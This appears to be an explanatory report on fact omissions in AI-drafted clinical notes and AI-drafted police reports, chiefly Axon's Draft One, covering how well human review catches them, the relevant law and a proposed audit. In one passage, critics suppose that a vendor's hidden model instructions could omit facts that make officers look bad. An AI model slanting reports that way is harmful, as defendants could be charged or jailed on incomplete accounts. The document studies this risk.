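In a review of 27 papers, which Medical Economics reported in September 2026, University of Edinburgh reviewers write that notes lose the patient's story, values and concerns, along with the small talk at the start of a visit, which can tell a clinician a lot. They add that notes often omit silences and sounds such as "um", which can show hesitation or doubt. Only 13 of the papers were empirical, and the discussion of risks rests largely on opinion pieces, so the review is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often these losses occur.

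Some items on the reviewers' list aren't omissions. A long silence is in the recording, so leaving it out of the note is an omission if the next clinician needed to know about it. But an audio recording doesn't include gestures, or anything a patient holds back because the visit is being recorded. The reviewers worry that patients may be less willing to talk about drugs, domestic violence or mental health. Testers can't detect that loss with a fact list made from the recording. They would have to compare what patients say in recorded and unrecorded visits.

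For facts in the recording, an audit can calculate recall separately for each speaker, as for a meeting. It should also separate medical facts from psychosocial ones, because Weiner and colleagues found a different gap for each.

### Whether the signing clinician catches omissions

Much of the case that scribes can be used safely depends on the clinician's review. Fox and colleagues note that in Great Britain a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to check doesn't count as a medical device, and this classification depends on the clinician doing the check.

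Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to catch, because they have to remember the visit to notice one, perhaps after seeing several other patients. A doctor in the Australian trial described a similar difficulty in checking what the draft did include, saying that they couldn't recall the whole consultation well enough to know whether everything in it had happened. The doctor thought that checking the draft could take as long as writing it.

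There is little direct experimental evidence on how well clinicians catch omissions when they check these notes. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed most of the omissions, even though they had the patient's message in front of them. A clinician signing a note usually relies on memory. Review worked much better in research cited in *For the record*, where it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often leaves a wrong word in the text, which is easier to notice than a gap.

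Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe company's comparison in which clinicians working without software found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many real errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged things that didn't matter. The experiment with strict and lenient instructions shows that a difference in standards alone could produce a gap of that size.

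The amount of editing doesn't show how well physicians check the drafts. In 960 notes from the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes exactly as drafted, according to the scribe's supplier. An unedited note may have needed no changes, since physicians had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they formally assessed. And a physician can rewrite half a note for style without noticing that an allergy is missing. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, which probably reflects personal taste as well as care.

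Fox and colleagues didn't measure what signing clinicians catch, and they recommend studying it next. A tester could take accurate drafts of simulated visits and remove one critical fact from some, add one false statement to others and leave the rest alone. The clinicians who held the visits would review the drafts at their normal speed, some immediately and others at the end of the day. The result would be

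catch rate = removed facts that the clinician restores ÷ all removed facts,

with a matching rate for the false statements. The untouched drafts would show how often clinicians add the same kind of fact without any prompting from an error. If the catch rate fell with the delay, memory would be a likely cause, and a clinic could improve it by having people sign sooner.

Attention may also fade as people begin to trust a product. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that nobody would be fully attentive to a fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones. His hospital has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it. He suggests marking drafts green when the system is certain and yellow when it couldn't make out a word or found a contradiction. That would direct attention to transcription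 errors, but it would help less with a fact that was transcribed correctly and then left out as unimportant, because the draft could still be green.

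## Checking police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some US police departments use software that drafts an officer's report from a body-camera recording, much as an AI scribe drafts a clinical note. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, a leading supplier of body cameras. Like a clinician, the officer has to check the draft and sign it. But a prosecutor may then use the report to help decide whether to charge someone, so a missing fact can lead to someone being jailed.

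### How the software makes a draft

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how officers use the software to draft a report. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads and speech recognition turns it into a transcript. About five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of about 200, 300–500 or 600–800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them. A language model then writes the narrative.

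The model doesn't receive the video images, so a draft based on the transcript alone "cannot include information that was not spoken aloud". If the man in the shop recording had answered a police officer's question by silently holding up his receipt, the draft would omit the receipt unless someone mentioned it or the officer added it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see while recording. This helps, but the draft then depends on what the officer chooses to say. If an officer says "he's reaching into his pocket" but doesn't mention the receipt that comes out, the transcript will include only the part that seems suspicious.

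Statements in languages other than English may also be missing. The guide lists English as the only supported language and tells officers to translate aloud, but Axon's product page advertises support for conversations that mix English and Spanish.

Where the transcript lacks something a report would normally contain, the draft has a bracketed gap for the officer to fill. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample draft about a speeding driver. The draft has seven gaps, including one for how the officer measured the speed and one for why the driver got only a warning. These gaps prevent some unmarked omissions, but only of facts that a report would normally contain. A receipt that nobody mentioned would probably not get a gap. The officer can also delete a gap instead of filling it.

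Before using the report, the officer signs a statement, which departments can reword. The default version confirms that the officer has reviewed the draft, made any necessary edits and believes it matches their recollection. Departments can also require officers to change between 10 and 40% of the words, or have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, that officers must remove. Neither setting checks for omissions. Deleting or moving words counts towards the required changes, so an officer could meet the requirement by removing an exculpatory fact. Officers can also find the absurd sentences without watching the recording.

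By default, Axon's Draft One doesn't work for felonies or incidents with an arrest, but departments can change this. Axon executives said that most departments using it at the time did so for all incidents, according to *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a white paper from the American Civil Liberties Union.

### Products that also use the picture

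Fortune (2024) reported that Axon experimented with software that summarised the video images but decided it wasn't ready. Some competitors do analyse the images. BizFayetteville describes Code Four, which police in Fayetteville use, as analysing both video and audio, and A&E describes a product called Abel similarly.

Such a product could detect the receipt, but these descriptions don't show how often it would. Published tests on body-camera pictures are scarce, so a department should run its own test with silent events before assuming that video solves the problem.

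### What the law requires

Stanley writes that in minor cases, the police report is often the only account, apart from the defendant's, that lawyers and judges have when they decide on charges, plea bargains and sentences. Body-camera footage may exist, but it is useful only if someone watches it.

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate a defendant's right to due process if they withhold favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. Under later decisions, evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. This resembles the decision-flip test for critical facts, with the outcome of the case as the decision. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the court made clear that the duty also covers favourable evidence known to the police, even if the prosecutor doesn't know about it.

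*Brady* requires the prosecution to disclose exculpatory evidence to the defence. It doesn't require an officer to include every exculpatory fact in a report, though state law or department policy may demand more. If the report omitted the receipt but the prosecution gave the defence the video in time, the prosecution would probably have met its duty. The defence lawyer would still have to find the relevant five seconds of video.

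A prosecutor who has read only the report may not know there is anything to disclose. Disclosure may also come too late, because many defendants plead guilty before trial. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that, before a plea agreement, prosecutors needn't disclose evidence that only undermines a witness's credibility. Lower courts disagree about whether prosecutors must disclose evidence of innocence by then. A complete report would therefore protect defendants during plea bargaining, when *Brady* may not.

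Stanley also asks whether prosecutors would have to disclose the AI's first draft. If the draft mentioned the receipt and the officer deleted it, the defence could use the deletion to challenge the officer's account. That seems like a good reason to keep the draft, whatever courts decide about disclosing it.

### What studies have measured

*No Man's Hand* (2024), the first randomised trial of Draft One, found that the software didn't save officers time. One explanation is that officers had to repair the drafts. According to a Forbes article about the trial, quoted by Cushing, Maass and Masnick on the news site Techdirt, officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, spent a significant amount of time removing irrelevant material, correcting errors and adding important facts that the drafts had missed. The trial didn't measure how complete the reports were.

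Three later studies asked people to judge the quality of reports, with different results.

| Study | Who judged | Result for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Axon's comparison | 24 experts who didn't know which reports used AI | 3.83 out of 5 with Draft One, 3.73 without; no significant difference |
| Survey after the randomised trial | Supervisors in the department | Supervisors perceived an improvement |
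| Blind review of reports from the trial | 92 experienced supervisors who didn't know which reports used AI | Lower ratings with AI |

Axon's comparison used 59 reports of each kind, each rated twice. The reports came from departments that had agreed to share data. Axon didn't randomly assign officers to use the software, so more careful officers or simpler incidents could explain some of the result or hide a difference.

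The survey that Boehme, Adams and colleagues describe in *Writing at the speed of hype* (2025) recorded the opinions of people who knew that the department was testing the software. The blind review is better evidence. According to an ACLU article, Adams and colleagues collected 354 evaluations of 80 reports, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. The reviewers averaged about 22 years' experience of approving reports, but could identify the AI-assisted ones no better than chance.

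Overall quality didn't differ significantly, but the reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). The estimated effect would move a report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The accuracy result is suggestive rather than conclusive, because accuracy was one of six ratings. If AI made no difference and the ratings were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. All six estimates were lower for the AI-assisted reports, but reviewers who dislike a report tend to mark it down on several scales, so this agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

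The reviewers approved about 22% of reports whether or not the officer had used AI. Adams and colleagues conclude that supervisors don't catch what a tool leaves out when it works only from a transcript, even though they rate its reports as less complete.

These ratings can't measure how many facts the reports omitted. In Axon's scheme, for example, a report scored 4 for completeness if it lacked one or two minor details and 3 if it lacked three or four. A reader who hasn't seen the recording can notice that a report doesn't explain an arrest, but not that it omits a receipt. A report that omits the receipt may look more complete, because nothing in it conflicts with the accusation.

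The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers had to correct prewritten reports with planted fabrications, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. The account gives no separate rate for omissions. The officers had no training in editing AI-written text, and they might do better with reports on their own cases than in a research exercise.

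None of these studies counted how many exculpatory facts from a recording were missing from the report, and no published study appears to have done so. It is therefore unknown how often Draft One or its competitors drop such facts, or whether they drop them more often than incriminating ones.

### The critics' case and the replies

Stanley argues that AI drafts can replace an officer's memory with the recording as a source of evidence. An officer may remember something the camera missed, but reading a draft based on the recording first may alter that memory. Stanley proposes that officers record their own spoken account, which software could transcribe and tidy up.

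Stanley's other main concern is the vendor's incentives. Police departments, not defendants, buy the software, so a vendor has a commercial reason to design it to suit the police. An Axon executive has said that the company's instructions to the language model cover what a good report should include and leave out, but Stanley objects that outsiders can't inspect them. An instruction to omit facts that make an officer look bad would affect every report. That risk is a reason to test the product and publish its instructions, though it isn't evidence that Axon has given the model such an instruction.

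Axon replies that it has set the model to avoid speculation and that an officer must approve every report. The City of Boulder, whose police use Draft One, acknowledges that drafts can contain mistakes and also relies on officers to correct them. But approval is a weak safeguard against omissions if officers miss them, as they did at Carnegie Mellon and physicians did when reviewing AI-drafted messages.

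The strongest reply is that officers also leave things out when they write without help. Axon's claim that a draft "does not forget details" because it comes from the recording is too strong, since a language model can omit something in its transcript. But a transcript may contain a remark that a tired officer wouldn't remember hours later, and an Oklahoma City sergeant told Fortune that one draft had included a fact he didn't remember hearing. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025), which is critical of the technology, accepts that it could in theory reduce accidental omissions of minor details.

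As with clinical notes, settling this would mean checking reports written without AI against recordings too.

More detail can also mislead. Stanley gives the example of an officer who searches someone without legal grounds. The software then finds a background remark in the recording that would have justified the search if the officer had heard it. A court deciding whether the search was lawful needs to know what the officer knew at the time, so the report should distinguish facts the officer noticed from facts that came to light later.

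### The four records

To find out whether the software or the officer left out a fact, an auditor needs the recording, the first draft, the edits and the final report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, found that Axon's Draft One didn't store the first draft. An Axon product manager had explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee compared the process to writing in a word processor, where nobody expects an officer to save every version, but EFF replied that a word processor doesn't write the first version.

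Axon has since added an option to keep first drafts. The table shows what is now available.

| Record | Availability with Draft One | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Depends on the department's rules for keeping evidence | What happened, and which facts somebody spoke aloud |
| First draft | Available only if the department turns on the option, which is off by default | Which facts the software conveyed |
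| Edits | Not saved | Who added or removed each fact, and when |
| Final report | Stored in the department's records system | What the prosecutor can read |

Without a record of the edits, an auditor who finds a fact in the first draft but not in the final report knows that someone removed it, but not whether it was the officer or a supervisor. Draft One also doesn't save the notes that an officer types or dictates before it writes the draft, though its log shows whether the officer supplied any. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the notes influenced what the model left out.

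### Rules on disclosure and keeping drafts

California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers police reports that AI drafts from body-camera or vehicle-camera recordings or from an officer's dictation (Aleshire & Wynder, *SB 524*). Every page must name the AI program and state that AI wrote the report fully or in part (LCW, *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, 2025).

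The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. The law doesn't treat the draft as the officer's statement, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. These rules provide three of the four records if the department also keeps the footage, but they don't require it to keep the edits.

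Software settings can undermine the rule. Draft One has an option that deletes a draft when the department deletes the recordings it was based on. If a department keeps reports longer than footage, the option would delete the draft too soon, and Axon advises such departments not to use it.

Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer that AI helped write the report and an officer's certification that they checked it for accuracy, according to EFF. Readers can't tell from the disclaimer what the report leaves out.

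Courts have begun to ask for more information. In Maricopa County, Arizona, court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released a man accused of drunk driving after reading that the officer had used Truleo, another AI report-writing product. Fenzel couldn't find probable cause because he couldn't tell whether AI had written some or all of the factual allegations (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*).

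In an email dated 10 November 2026, Maricopa County prosecutors warned police that they didn't yet know exactly what judges expected from an AI disclosure. They offered a template, described in The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). The template states that the officer used AI only as a writing aid, for purposes such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation. That wording wouldn't suit a report drafted from body-camera audio, because the software selects facts from the transcript.

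Two days later, police in Gilbert, in the same county, arrested a woman after a family dispute. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, assault with a knife. The report, written with Draft One, stated that she had made no specific threats and hadn't moved towards the alleged victim. The case shows that exculpatory facts can survive in an AI-assisted report, but not how often they do or whether the software or the officer included them.

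### An audit that compares the four records

An audit would begin with a random sample of reports. The auditors would list the facts in each recording before seeing the draft or the report, so that neither could influence the list. A defence lawyer and a prosecutor could then independently mark which facts are critical and whether each is exculpatory, incriminating or neutral. They would also note whether someone said the fact aloud, because Draft One works from the audio and can't be expected to pick up facts that nobody mentioned.

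The auditors would then look for each fact in the first draft and the final report.

| In the first draft? | In the final report? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The fact survived |
| No | Yes | The draft lacked the fact, and someone restored it |
| No | No | The draft lacked the fact, and the final report still does |
| Yes | No | Someone removed the fact |

The edits would show whether the officer or a supervisor made each change. They would also show when a supervisor deleted a fact that the officer had restored, even if the final report looked as if nobody had restored it. If a spoken fact was missing from the draft, the transcript would show whether speech recognition or the language model lost it.

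Suppose an audit covers 200 exculpatory and 200 incriminating facts, all of them spoken aloud, and the edits show that officers made every change. These invented results show why the first draft is necessary:

| | Exculpatory | Incriminating |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the first draft | 60 | 50 |
| Restored by the officer | 15 | 30 |
| Removed by the officer | 7 | 3 |
| Missing from the final report | 52 (26%) | 23 (11.5%) |

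The number of facts missing from a final report equals the number missing from the draft, minus those officers restored, plus those they removed. The gap between the omission rates for exculpatory and incriminating facts was 5 percentage points in the first drafts and 14.5 in the final reports. Most of the final gap arose during editing, because officers restored 60% of the missing incriminating facts but only 25% of the missing exculpatory ones. An auditor with only the recordings and final reports might have blamed the software for the whole gap.

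The officer signs that the report matches their own recollection, so they may have good reason to delete a remark that only the microphone picked up. The auditors should ask for the reason before deciding whether the deletion was wrong. A gap in the first drafts wouldn't prove that the software favours the prosecution. Proving that would require staged encounters with matched exculpatory and incriminating facts.

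The audit should also include reports that officers wrote without AI, checked against their recordings in the same way. If a department randomly assigns officers to write with or without the software, as the Manchester trial did, the difference in missing facts would show whether AI makes the final reports more or less complete. Such checks are possible in ordinary police work, since Boulder's police have tried comparing AI-assisted reports with footage every month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.
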